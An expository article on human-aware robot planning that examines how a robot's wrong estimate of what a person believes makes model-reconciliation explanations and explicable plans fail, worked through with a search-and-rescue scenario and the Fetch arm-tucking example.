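# When a robot is wrong about what people expect: failures of explicable planning and explanation

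## What a robot assumes about the person watching it

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how robots and other software can choose sequences of actions that make sense to people. An ordinary planner looks for the most efficient way to reach a goal. A human-aware planner also keeps an estimate of what a nearby person believes about the robot, and uses it either to make the robot act as that person expects or to explain why it will not. When the estimate is wrong, both uses fail, often in ways the robot cannot detect.

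The field's usual example is a search-and-rescue robot, which *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, uses throughout. The robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on a floor plan that predates the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some corridors, and collapsed walls have opened new passages. The robot has to photograph a certain spot, but the route the commander expects it to take is blocked. Two others remain. One goes through a new passage and takes the least effort. The other follows corridors the commander knows about, but the robot must first clear rubble from one of them, which takes a lot of effort. The first route runs through a wall on the commander's floor plan, so taking it would look like a mistake. The robot could send the commander every change to the map, but the commander is also running the rest of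 the operation and may not have time to read them.

### Planning models and optimal plans

A planning model is a formal description of a task. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write it as $\mathcal{M} = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$, where $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the passage from P6 to P7 is clear"; $A$ is the set of actions; $I$ is the starting state; $G$ is the goal; and $C$ gives the cost of each action. A state lists the facts that currently hold, and any fact not listed counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, to drive from P6 to P7, the robot must be at P6 and the passage must be clear. After the drive, the robot is at P7 and no longer at P6.

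A plan $\pi$ is a sequence of actions. Its cost in a model, $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$, is the sum of its actions' costs if the plan reaches the goal in that model, and infinite if it does not. An optimal plan has the lowest cost of any plan in the model, written $C^*(\mathcal{M})$. In the rescue, the opened passage is not on the commander's floor plan, so the route through it is optimal in the robot's model but has infinite cost in the commander's.

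### Three models, often under one symbol

The robot model, $\mathcal{M}^R$, is the robot's own description of the task. The person's model, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, is what the person actually believes about the robot's task and abilities. The robot cannot observe the person's model, so it uses an assumed human model, $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$, as its estimate. An assumed human model is misspecified if it differs from the person's model or misrepresents how the person reasons.

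In the literature, the robot's estimate of the human's model is easily confused with the model itself. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* gives the estimate its own symbol, then in the same paragraph uses one symbol for both because the robot has access only to the estimate. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, state that their "human mental model" is the robot's approximation, since there is "no PDDL inside the human's head". (PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for planning models.) This shorthand matters when evaluating an algorithm, though not when writing one, because the definitions below all count a plan as expected, or as explained, when a calculation on the robot's own estimate gives the required result.

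The robot may also be wrong about the building, which is a separate problem. As Sreedharan and colleagues note, a robot can only explain what it takes to be true. People also have a model of their own abilities, and the 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues warns against substituting it for their model of the robot. For example, a robot that records how commanders move through buildings learns what commanders can do, but not what they think a robot can do.

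### Acting as expected, or explaining

A robot whose best plan would puzzle the observer has two options. It can choose an explicable plan, one whose cost in the person's model is at or near the lowest the person thinks possible. The plan must still work in the robot model, and the robot checks the rest on its estimate:

$$\pi \text{ reaches } G^R \text{ in } \mathcal{M}^R \quad\text{and}\quad C(\pi, \widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h) \approx C^*(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h)$$

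The robot may pay for this by giving up its own cheapest plan.

Its other option is to keep the cheapest plan and change the person's mind. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, introduced this idea, and it is the origin of the framework. Earlier work mostly had the planner justify a plan in terms of its own model, which they called a soliloquy. In model reconciliation the robot tells the person a set of facts $E$ that makes the plan the best one available in their updated model:

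$$\widehat{\mathcal{M}} = \widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h + E, \qquad C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*(\mathcal{M}^R), \qquad C(\pi, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*(\widehat{\mathcal{M}})$$

Every fact in $E$ has to agree with the robot model, so the robot cannot offer a convenient lie. The last condition requires more than a workable plan. If the robot shows only that its route is passable, another error on the commander's map may still make a different route look better, and the commander could still ask why the robot didn't take it.

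A planner can also combine explicable planning with explanation. In the rescue demonstration, the planner minimises the number of facts it must explain plus a constant $\alpha$ times the extra cost of departing from its best plan. With a low $\alpha$, the robot clears the rubble and has to report one fact, that the passage from P1 to P8 is closed. With a higher $\alpha$, it takes the new opening and has to report three facts: the same closure and two passages that are now clear. Both counts depend on what the robot assumes the commander already knows.

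The literature distinguishes explanations by how much they tell:

- A minimally complete explanation (MCE) is the smallest set of facts that makes the plan optimal in the updated assumed human model.
- A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) is the smallest explanation that stays valid whatever remaining model differences the person later learns. An MCE can collapse when the person picks up one more true fact, as happens with a robot that must tuck in its arm before it drives.
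- A full-difference explanation states every difference between the robot model and the assumed human model. The papers call it a model patch explanation.

An explanation can leave out many of the differences between the two models. In the 2017 tests by Chakraborti and colleagues, the models differed in ten ways in problems about stacking blocks, but MCEs needed only two or three facts and MMEs three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five facts, so little could be left out. The robot's estimate of the human model matters because the search for an MCE starts there. The search changes the estimate one step at a time toward the robot's model until the plan becomes optimal, so it can only pick from differences between those two models. The MME's guarantee has the same limit, because it covers only the remaining differences that the robot has on record.

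### How the estimate can be wrong

The simplest error is to assume the person knows too little. For example, a firefighter has already radioed the commander that the passage from P1 to P8 is closed, but the robot reports the closure anyway. This is a redundant explanation, one that states something the person already believed. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that such repetition can annoy people and may lower their trust in the robot, which is plausible, but their paper doesn't measure either effect.

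A robot can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the person knows more than they do. For example, it wrongly assumes that the commander has seen its camera footage of the collapsed wall, so it drives toward the opening without explaining why. This is a missed explanation, in which the robot either says nothing or states true facts that don't correct the belief that caused the confusion.

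A robot can also fail to give a needed explanation when its estimate of the person's beliefs omits a false one. Suppose the commander believes that an unlocked door on the robot's route is locked, but the robot's assumed human model has it unlocked. Both models the robot compares then have the door unlocked, so a search over their differences will not select it. Even an explanation that covers every difference between the two models will leave the door out.

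The notation can represent ignorance and false belief identically, because an unlisted fact counts as false. A commander who has never heard of the passage and one who is certain it is bricked up get the same model. The difference matters for a simplified method in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, which treats the person's model as a less detailed version of the robot's and explains by supplying the missing detail that rules out the person's alternative plan. If the person has incorrect beliefs about those details, the method can still refute the alternative, but Sreedharan and colleagues say it needs an additional mechanism to convince the person that the robot's own plan is valid. They suggest letting people ask about particular steps.

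The robot can also be wrong about the form of the person's knowledge. It may use a vocabulary or a level of detail that the person does not share. For example, the robot plans over numbered waypoints, while the commander thinks in terms of wings and stairwells, so a message about P6 and P7 is true but useless to the commander. The problem is worse for a robot that has learned its own internal representation, which may have no direct translation into human terms.

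The framework also assumes that the person is a perfect planner. Its test is whether the plan is optimal in the updated model, on the assumption that the person will then see that it is. Chakraborti and colleagues said in 2017 that they were implicitly giving the human the same planning ability as the machine. A commander with a fully corrected map of a large building may still not work out that the long way round is quickest. Sreedharan and colleagues propose allowing a margin, so that the person's best plan need only come within some distance of the true optimum. This accounts for people who plan slightly badly, but not for someone who judges plans by something other than cost, such as whether the robot performs the actions they had in mind.

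Some estimates describe an average user rather than any particular person. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that software makers commonly build such generic models. Learning from data does not remove the problem, since researchers who fit a model to one group of people must assume that the eventual user resembles them. A robot with a model of the typical commander might work for one who has operated it for years and already knows about the new opening. The robot spends considerable effort clearing rubble to stay on the familiar corridors, although this commander expected it to use the opening. It has given up its easiest route without matching any actual person's expectation.

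An estimate can also be out of date. In the rescue, the robot and commander start with the same map, but their maps diverge as the robot sees more of the building. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) lists this kind of divergence among the settings where the user's and machine's models come to differ. The commander's beliefs also change through radio messages, forgetting, and the robot's earlier explanations, so an estimate that was correct at the entrance may be wrong an hour later.

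Any of these errors can lead the robot to wrongly count a plan as understood. It then stops explaining, because its formulas are satisfied, and it may base its next explanation on the assumption that the last one worked. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* considers a closely related case, in which the robot is wrong about what the person can do. Chakraborti and colleagues call the real human model an "unknown unknown" in this case and concede that reconciliation would not work. They propose that the robot watch the person's reaction. If the explanation leaves the person unsatisfied, the robot should conclude that its picture of them is wrong and seek more information. This works when a commander objects, but not when a puzzled commander is busy and lets the matter pass, because the robot then sees no sign of dissatisfaction.

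### The known model as a first step

In the 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has no direct access to the human's model and would have to learn it, and that the learned version might differ from the robot's own model in form and level of abstraction. To concentrate on generating explanations, they then assume that the human's model is available in the same notation as the robot's. For their experiments, they made each "human" model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model, so the robot's estimate of it was correct by construction. In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the known model as "a first step" and admit that it is hard to achieve in practice. By then the same research group had begun to relax the assumption, for instance with conformant explanations, which work for every human model the robot considers possible.

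Recent papers from applied settings argue more bluntly that a robot's estimate of the human model will be wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither the person nor the robot is likely to begin with a complete model of the task. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls a known human model unrealistic for assistive robots, because supplying one would burden the people the robot is there to help. It adds that people sometimes do not realise that the robot does not know an object or action, and so would not think to mention it. These arguments do not show how much damage a given error does.

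*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports that one worker leaves for the next. It reconciles conflicting accounts of the task instead of modelling the incoming worker, because that person may not have been chosen when the report must be written, has unknown prior knowledge, and cannot answer questions in advance.

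## How a wrong assumption spoils an explanation: a worked example

The robot that has to tuck in its arm before it drives is a real one called Fetch, which has wheels, one arm and a torso that rises and lowers. If it drives with its arm out and its torso up, it may topple. Sreedharan and colleagues use it as a running example in their 2021 paper, which includes a photograph of a Fetch with a fractured head. The rule isn't obvious to someone steering the robot, so the robot often has something to explain. The example is also small enough that we can work out by hand what a person would expect given any set of beliefs, including beliefs the robot is mistaken about.

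### The plan and the robot's estimate

The robot Fetch has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. Tucking also lowers the torso so that the arm can rest on the base, so the plan needs no separate crouching step. Fetch can crouch without tucking, but crouching alone does not make it ready to move.

The assumed human model is simpler than the robot model:

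| Action | Robot model | Assumed human model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a crouched torso | Requires neither |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and crouches | Only tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Crouches | Crouches |

So three facts separate the two models:

- The tucking rule: moving requires a tucked arm.
- The crouching rule: moving requires crouching.
- The side effect: tucking also crouches.

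A person who knows none of these expects three steps: pick up, move, put down. If every step counts equally, the robot's four-step plan is worse than the best plan in the assumed human model, which has three steps. The tuck looks like wasted effort, and the robot has to explain it.

To find an MCE, the robot adds facts to its estimate and works out the best plan after each change. Adding the tucking rule makes the robot's own four-step plan the best one. If the robot adds only the crouching rule, the best plan is to pick up, crouch, move and put down. The robot's own plan can't be carried out in this model, because tucking leaves the torso up and the robot can't move. Adding only the side effect doesn't change the best plan, since moving still requires no preparation. The MCE is therefore just one of the three facts, the tucking rule.

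### One explanation, several listeners

The robot says that moving requires a tucked arm. Whether this explains anything depends on what the listener already believed. Each person in the table matches the assumed human model except for any difference listed in the first column. In the last row, the robot has a different estimate and says nothing.

| What the person believes | Best plan before | What the robot tells them | Best plan after | The robot's plan, in their eyes | Result |
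|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the robot assumes | Pick up, move, put down (3) | The tucking rule | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Optimal | Explained |
| Already knows the tucking rule | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | The tucking rule | The same (4) | Optimal all along | Redundant explanation |
| Knows the crouching rule but not the side effect | Pick up, crouch, move, put down (4) | The tucking rule | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down (5) | Impossible | Missed explanation |
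| Thinks the robot cannot tuck its arm while holding a block | Pick up, move, put down (3) | The tucking rule | Tuck, pick up, move, put down (4) | Impossible | Missed explanation |
| Does not know the tucking rule, but the robot assumes they do | Pick up, move, put down (3) | Nothing | The same (3) | One step too long | Missed explanation |

The redundant explanation does the least harm, because the person only loses a moment hearing something they already knew. They may have read about the arm in the manual, and the robot would have said nothing if it had correctly estimated what they knew.

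The explanation fails for the person who knows the crouching rule because they know more than the robot assumed. Somebody who had never heard of crouching would have accepted it. This person believes the robot and adds a tuck to the crouch they already expected, so the plan they now expect has five steps. As far as they can tell, the robot is about to drive off without crouching. They needed to hear that tucking also makes the robot crouch. That one fact would have made the robot's plan as short as any they could think of, so the right explanation for them was no longer than the one they got.

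In Sreedharan and colleagues' version, the person ends up with the same beliefs but acquires them in a different order. The person accepts the MCE, later learns that moving requires crouching, and then can no longer make sense of the plan. The researchers treat this as a weakness that appears when the person learns more. But a person may already know the crouching rule before the robot says anything, in which case the MCE never works.

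The fourth listener wrongly believes that the robot can't tuck its arm while holding a block. This is an easy mistake to make, because a robot holding a block looks as if its arm is full. After hearing the tucking rule, this listener expects the robot to tuck first and then pick up the block. This assumes that picking up a block leaves the arm tucked. The paper prints the definitions of moving, tucking and crouching, but not of picking up. If picking up untucks the arm, the listener can find no plan at all. In either case, the robot's plan has it tuck while holding the block, which the listener thinks it can't do.

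More facts from the robot do not help this person. Suppose the robot gives them the MME, which consists of the side effect and the crouching rule. They now expect it to pick up the block, crouch and move, but they still believe it can't tuck with a block in its hand. Telling them all three differences doesn't correct that belief either, because neither of the models the robot compares contains the mistake. The same was true of the door that the commander wrongly thought was locked.

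In the last row, the robot wrongly assumes the person knows the tucking rule. It calculates that its plan already looks optimal to them, so it gives no explanation, and the person sees it fold its arm for no apparent reason.

### Why the longer explanation repairs one of the failures

A person who knows the crouching rule but not the side effect already knows half of the MME and learns about the side effect from the other half. The robot's plan then works in their model, and no shorter plan does.

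The MME contains the missing fact because of how the robot searches for it. The robot starts from its own model, where the plan is optimal, and looks for the largest set of facts it can leave unsaid while keeping the plan optimal. It can leave out either the tucking rule or the crouching rule, but not both, because then nothing requires the robot to tuck and the three-step plan looks best again. It can't leave out the side effect, because somebody who knows both rules but not the side effect expects five steps. So it has to state the side effect and one of the two rules.

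So there are two MMEs of equal length. Sreedharan and colleagues print the one with the crouching rule and note that MMEs need not be unique. The two are equally good under the definition, but they leave a person with different beliefs. Someone who knew nothing before and hears the printed one may conclude that the robot could just as well crouch with its arm out. That imagined plan also has four steps, so the robot's plan ties for best and counts as explained. If the same person later steers the robot, they may leave the arm out and tip it over. The other MME, which pairs the side effect with the tucking rule, prevents this. The person may still not know that moving requires crouching, but any plan they make will include a tuck, which also makes the robot crouch.

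A person can know or not know each of the three facts, which gives eight possible listeners if nobody holds any other false belief. Four of them already see the robot's plan as optimal and need no explanation. Of the other four, the MCE convinces two. It fails with the two who know the crouching rule but not the side effect, one of whom also knew the tucking rule from the start. Either of the longer MMEs works for all eight. The eight listeners are not equally likely, so these counts don't measure how often a real robot would fail.

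### Too little credit and too much

The same reasoning works for any planning task. Let $D$ be the set of all differences between the robot model and the assumed human model. By the definition that Sreedharan and colleagues give, an explanation $E$, chosen from $D$, is monotonic if

$$C(\pi, \widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h + S) = C^*(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h + S) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } E \subseteq S \subseteq D$$

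The plan has to be optimal both for a person who hears only the explanation and for a person who also learns any of the other facts in $D$.

Now suppose the robot underestimates what the person knows, and they already know a set of facts $K$ from $D$. Their actual model is $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h + K$, and after the explanation it becomes $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h + (E \cup K)$. Since $E \cup K$ contains $E$ and lies within $D$, the condition applies and the plan is optimal for this person too. However, the explanation repeats any facts in $E$ that they already knew. The same argument applies when the robot attributes a false belief to the person that they don't hold, because correcting that belief is one of the differences in $D$.

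This is an inference from the published definition. Sreedharan and colleagues present monotonicity as protection against what a person learns after the explanation, but the condition does not depend on when the person learned it.

This protection does not cover other errors in the robot's estimate. If the robot overestimates what the person knows, its estimate contains a true fact that the person lacks. The robot model also contains that fact, so it is not in $D$, and no choice of $S$ describes what this person believes after the explanation. The same is true if the person holds a false belief that appears in neither model. An explanation may still happen to work for such people, but the definition gives no reason to expect it.

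The silent robot from the table wrongly assumes that the person knows the tucking rule. If it used MMEs, it would mention that tucking also makes it crouch, so that the person won't be confused if they ever learn the crouching rule. But this person doesn't know why the robot should tuck at all, so they would still expect three steps. A full-difference explanation would add the crouching rule, which would happen to give them a reason for the tuck. If the robot had assumed they knew all three facts, none of these methods would have produced any explanation.

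A robot that is unsure what people know should therefore lean towards assuming they know less, if it uses MMEs or full-difference explanations. This is not safe with MCEs, as the example of the person who knew the crouching rule shows. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues report a related result for the simplified method that treats the person's model as a less detailed version of the robot's. Even if the robot underestimates what the person knows, it can still find an explanation that rules out the alternative plan the person had in mind.

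In the tests by Chakraborti and colleagues, MMEs were no longer than MCEs in eight of the twelve problems, so in those the protection of an MME would have required no extra facts. In the other four, all about stacking blocks, it would have required one to three. Computing time was a bigger obstacle. In the block problems and in a set of problems about planetary rovers, finding an MME took between five minutes and just over an hour, while finding an MCE took about two minutes at most. In delivery problems, MMEs were quicker to find than MCEs.

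Pessimism also slows the search, because it gives the robot more differences to consider. In one block problem, Chakraborti and colleagues found an MCE in 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways, but needed nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

A robot can also overestimate what a person knows on one point and underestimate it on another, and then a true explanation can make them misunderstand the plan. Suppose the robot thinks the person knows the side effect but not the tucking rule, when the reverse is true. This person already expects the robot's four steps and needs no explanation. But the robot thinks they expect three, and that telling them either the tucking rule or the crouching rule would correct this. Each explanation is one fact long, and the published search breaks such ties at random. If it picks the tucking rule, the person hears something they already knew.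 If it picks the crouching rule, they conclude that the robot needs a separate crouch, and the plan they had understood now looks impossible.

### Why the robot does not notice

The MCE search stops when the robot's plan is optimal in the updated assumed human model. This test uses only the robot's plan, its estimate of the person's model and the facts it adds to that estimate, not the person's actual model, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$.

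In the first four rows of the table, the robot has the same plan and the same estimate, so it does the same calculation each time. It adds the tucking rule, compares 4 with 4 and stops. The silent robot gets 4 and 4 before it adds anything. By its own calculation, the robot has explained its plan to all five people, and it has no reason to treat the last three differently from the first.

Allowing for people who plan imperfectly, by accepting any plan within some margin of the best one, does not help. Two of the people think the robot's plan is impossible, so for them its cost is infinite and exceeds any finite margin. The robot would also apply the margin to its own estimate. A margin wide enough to allow one extra step would make matters worse here, because the robot would then consider its unexplained tuck acceptable even if its estimate were correct. Explanations designed to hold for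 a set of possible models cover more cases, but the robot still supplies the set.

The published simulations could not have exposed the problem either. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated people by deleting parts of the robot's model. This can simulate a person who doesn't know the tucking rule, but not one who believes in an extra rule, such as that tucking requires an empty hand.

Some of these failures may disappear once the robot starts to move. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that a person who sees an action succeed when they expected it to fail can correct their own beliefs. The person who thought Fetch couldn't tuck with a block in its hand will see it do so. The person expecting a separate crouch may notice the torso sinking as the arm folds. But someone who doesn't know the tucking rule sees only that Fetch tucked its arm and then drove. That doesn't show that the tuck was necessary,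 so this person can stay puzzled however long they watch. Watching also can't help a commander who has to approve the plan before the robot carries it out.

A person's agreement also does not prove that the models match. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) gives an example in which a person and a robot talk until they agree on a plan for stacking blocks, although the person still has a wrong rule for unstacking them. The error does not affect that plan, so the robot cannot detect it until a later task depends on that rule.

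### Is estimating the person a separate problem?

Defenders of the framework reply that a wrong estimate is a failure of learning, and that they are studying explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues made this distinction in 2017 when they set aside how a robot would learn the human's model. Sreedharan and colleagues used it in 2021 to justify leaving some methods out of their user studies. They argue that explanations for uncertain models have the same properties as the basic kinds and differ only in how the robot estimates the person's model, which they call "a learning problem outside of the scope of this paper". At the end of the paper, they say that learning mental models is an active area of research that they have left "mostly untouched".

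This division of work is reasonable. The search accepts an estimate from any source, and if the estimate is right, the explanation meets its definition. Other researchers have worked on how to learn the estimate. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) describes a system that starts by treating every possible human model as equally likely, then adjusts the probabilities as it argues with the person. The system assumes that it shares a vocabulary with the person, but it allows the person to hold beliefs in that vocabulary that the robot does not. It could therefore, in principle, represent a false belief like the one about tucking with a full hand. A learner that only estimated which of the robot's facts the person knows would never find such a belief.

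The reply does not account for the method of explanation, which determines which estimation errors matter. Failing to recognize that someone knows the tucking rule wastes a moment of their time, but wrongly assuming that they know it leaves them without the explanation. Failing to recognize that they know the crouching rule ruins an MCE but does no harm to an MME. A learner that tried only to get as many facts right as possible would count each of these as one mistake. To do better, it would have to weight mistakes by how much they harm the kind of explanation the robot will build on its estimate.

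The division also leaves the learner with little evidence. Because the robot's test passes whether or not the person has understood, explaining a plan produces no record of failures to learn from. The evidence has to come from what the person asks or how they answer. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* relies on such evidence the most and does without a full model of the person. When someone asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with what the robot knows about objects and actions. If the action is possible, the robot tells them so. The person with the false belief about tucking needs this correction, but they would have to ask first, and someone who is sure that the robot can't tuck its arm while holding a block may see no reason to.

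## Plans that match expectations nobody holds

A robot that behaves as people expect does not have to explain itself. But if it is wrong about what they expect, they see an odd plan with no explanation, and the robot has usually passed up a more efficient plan.

Planners produce explicable plans in two main ways. Some search with an assumed human model for a plan close to what that model predicts. Others do without the model and learn from people's ratings how expected a plan looks. Both weigh the robot's cost against the person's surprise, typically by looking for the plan that minimises

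$$C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) + w \cdot d(\pi)$$

where $d(\pi)$ is the distance between the plan and what the person expects, and the designer picks the weight $w$. The robot cannot simply copy the expected plan, because it may be too expensive or, like the blocked route in the rescue, impossible.

### Searching with an assumed human model

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, start with both models in hand. From the assumed human model, the planner computes the expected plans, meaning the optimal plans in that model. It then measures in three ways how far a robot plan lies from them. Action distance is the share of actions that two plans do not have in common:

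$$\delta_A(\pi,\pi') = 1-\frac{|A(\pi)\cap A(\pi')|}{|A(\pi)\cup A(\pi')|}$$

Causal-link distance makes the same comparison for pairs of consecutive steps where the first makes the second possible. State-sequence distance compares the situations the two plans pass through. A self-driving car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the action distance between them is zero. Their state sequences differ from the first step, when one car is signaling and the other is crossing the line.

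People then watch robot plans and mark each action as explicable or not. The plan's score is the fraction of actions they mark as explicable. If a passenger objects only to the late signal that follows three steering moves, the plan scores 3/4. A regression model learns to predict this score from a plan's three distances to the nearest expected plan. The planner then searches for plans with high predicted scores and a cost below a set limit. It keeps searching after it finds its first solution, because one odd action at the end can lower the score of a plan that began well.

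Kulkarni and colleagues tried this on a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers rated 40 plans, with four drivers rating each plan, and answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. The researchers built the assumed human model from the majority answers. Their best regression method accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the scores. Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems, and the explicable plan's average score was higher than the optimal plan's in all 13. The explicable plan was suboptimal in seven of the problems and optimal in the other six.

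Their other test used a Fetch, the robot from the arm-tucking example, to deliver drinks and electronic devices on a tray. An expert wrote the assumed human model based on what people usually expect of robots of that shape, and penalized carrying a cup beside a device that a spill could ruin. Nine people judged plans for eight new problems and again preferred the explicable ones. All eight explicable plans were suboptimal because the robot made separate trips for cups and devices. The regression fitted less well here, at 75 percent.

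Comparing each plan with the nearest expected plan makes the predicted score optimistic. Suppose the assumed human model contains two equally short routes, left and right. The robot goes left and finds no difference between its plan and the left-hand route, but the person expected it to go right. Sreedharan and colleagues accept in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the robot can never know which plan the person is comparing with its own, and they use the nearest one instead.

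### Learning labels in place of a model

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, assume that people make sense of a plan by attaching a task to each action, and they do not write down a human model. For example, someone watching a rover that must store a sample and photograph two sites might label its actions "collect", "store" or "observe". If the rover drives to a neighbouring square and straight back, the observer may have no label for the return trip, which then counts as inexplicable. The plan's explicability is the fraction of its actions that have a label.

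The robot learns these labels from examples, using a conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences. The planner can then label several candidate plans and pick the most explicable, or use the predicted labels to guide its search as it builds a plan.

In the rover simulation, a program replaced the human labeller and left unlabelled any action that brought the rover no closer to its publicly known goal. The researchers gave the rover hidden places to visit, which made it wander, and trained the labelling model on 1,000 plans. On new plans, the model's predictions were generally between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true values. When the planner used the predictions of how easily people could foresee the next task, its plans were on average up to 12 percent longer than an ordinary planner's.

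Zhang and colleagues then had a real robot build towers from light and heavy blocks that looked the same. Heavy blocks took the robot more effort to lift, so its least-effort plan sometimes included extra steps to avoid lifting one. The training set had 23 problems, with plans and labels made by hand. Thirteen people watched videos of the explicable plan and the least-effort plan for each of eight new problems, which the researchers had chosen because the least-effort plan was likely to look odd. The viewers found a task for 97 percent of the actions in the explicable plans and 78 percent in the least-effort plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 and the least-effort plans 6.92.

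This success depends on the viewers not knowing which blocks are heavy. Someone who had loaded the table would know, and would expect the robot to leave the heavy block where it was. If the robot followed the explicable plan, that person would see it lift the heavy block for no apparent reason.

### A compromise that suits no one

When people disagree about what the robot should do, learning from all of them together can produce a plan that none of them expects. In this constructed example, two equally large groups have different ideas of how much effort each of three corridors takes:

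| | Left corridor | Middle corridor | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 12 | 15 |

A robot that learns the averages takes the middle corridor. Nobody in either group thinks this is the best route, although the robot calculates that it is the most expected one. The middle corridor has the lowest average as long as each group makes up more than a fifth of the people.

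Whether that is a mistake depends on how people react to small departures from the route they had in mind. If they tolerate a route slightly worse than the best, the middle corridor is a sensible compromise, since it is only 2 worse than the best for everyone, while either outer corridor is 10 worse for half of them. If they notice any departure, the middle corridor surprises everybody. A robot that can talk can also explain itself, and one explanation can sometimes work for two teammates with different beliefs.

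Kulkarni and colleagues' regression averages in this way because it fits one prediction for each plan to the ratings of several people. That may have done little harm in the car test. Any disagreement among drivers who rated the same plan makes the fit worse. If the researchers computed the 90 percent fit on individual ratings, as their count of 159 training samples suggests, those drivers mostly agreed. The delivery test leaves more room for disagreement. In both tests, the researchers also averaged the final scores over people, so a plan that half the judges found normal and half found bizarre would score the same as one that everybody found mediocre.

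The car's assumed human model used the majority answer to each question rather than an average, and left out two questions on which the drivers split 11 to 9. A model built this way can also fit nobody. If three people each reject a different one of three statements, every statement has majority support, but no one accepts all three. In the car survey, the 20 drivers gave 19 minority answers to the six remaining questions, so at least one driver and at most 15 agreed with every majority answer.

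The model may have fitted fewer drivers than that, because the paper's table and text are inconsistent on one question. In the table, 15 drivers want the car to wait at a four-way stop until the junction is clear, and five want it to go when its turn comes. In the text, going in turn is the agreed answer, and it is built into the model. If the table is right, at most five of the 20 drivers shared all the expectations in the model.

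The labelling method of Zhang and colleagues also learns one pattern for everyone, but it predicts labels instead of a mean score. When people label the same kind of action differently, it would tend to predict the more common label, which suits only the larger group. Their tests do not show how well this works, because a program labelled the rover plans and the tower training set was small and made by hand.

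### What a wrong guess costs

In a later study with people, Chakraborti and colleagues recorded what explicable plans cost the robot in the rescue scenario:

| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable plan | 16 | None |

The ratios are rough because not every map offered all three kinds of plan. Still, the explicable plan's cost was nearly three times that of the optimal plan, an increase of 10.5 that spared the robot from explaining two or three facts. This can be worth it when the radio link is poor or the commander is too busy to listen.

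Participants asked for an explanation of an explicable plan about a third of the time, even though they were looking at the map the robot assumed they had. If the assumed map is wrong, the robot may incur the 10.5 in plan cost and still take a route the commander did not expect. Unlike a redundant explanation, an unneeded detour through rubble uses up the robot's time and battery and gives the commander no message that might clear up the confusion. The compromise risks less because its plan cost is 3 above the optimum and it comes with one fact, though a robot with a wrong estimate may choose the wrong fact.

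### Limiting the loss

The weighted sum does not limit this loss. Cost and distance are on different scales, so a designer who picks a weight cannot easily tell how much cost the robot will accept to make its plan less surprising. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the danger with a robot arm that has to hand someone a box. The person expects it to put the box down at the nearer of two spots, where there is a small chance of knocking over a cup. Knocking over an empty cup hardly matters, but a spill from a full one could cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full, and a robot that gives priority to their expectations would use the near spot either way.

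Their solution is a hard limit. They describe behaviour by a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and measure it by its return, the total reward the robot can expect. The planner looks for the policy with the highest return in the assumed human model, $V_H$, among those that keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of the best possible return in the robot model, $V_R$:

$$\max_\pi V_H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_R(\pi, s) \ge \delta\, V_R^*(s) \ \text{ for every state } s$$

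The condition has to hold in every state, so the robot cannot start safely and become unsafe partway through. One policy can look more expected than another from some starting points and less expected from others, so there may be several solutions and no single best one. One of the paper's algorithms finds them all, and a faster one finds a single solution.

In one of their simulations, a robot has to travel along a cliff. It can walk safely at the edge, for a return of 94, but the person thinks it might slip. The longest detour away from the edge returns 90, so the researchers suggest setting $\delta$ at about 90/94, or 0.957. This lets the robot take the detour the person expects, but not a plan with a much lower return.

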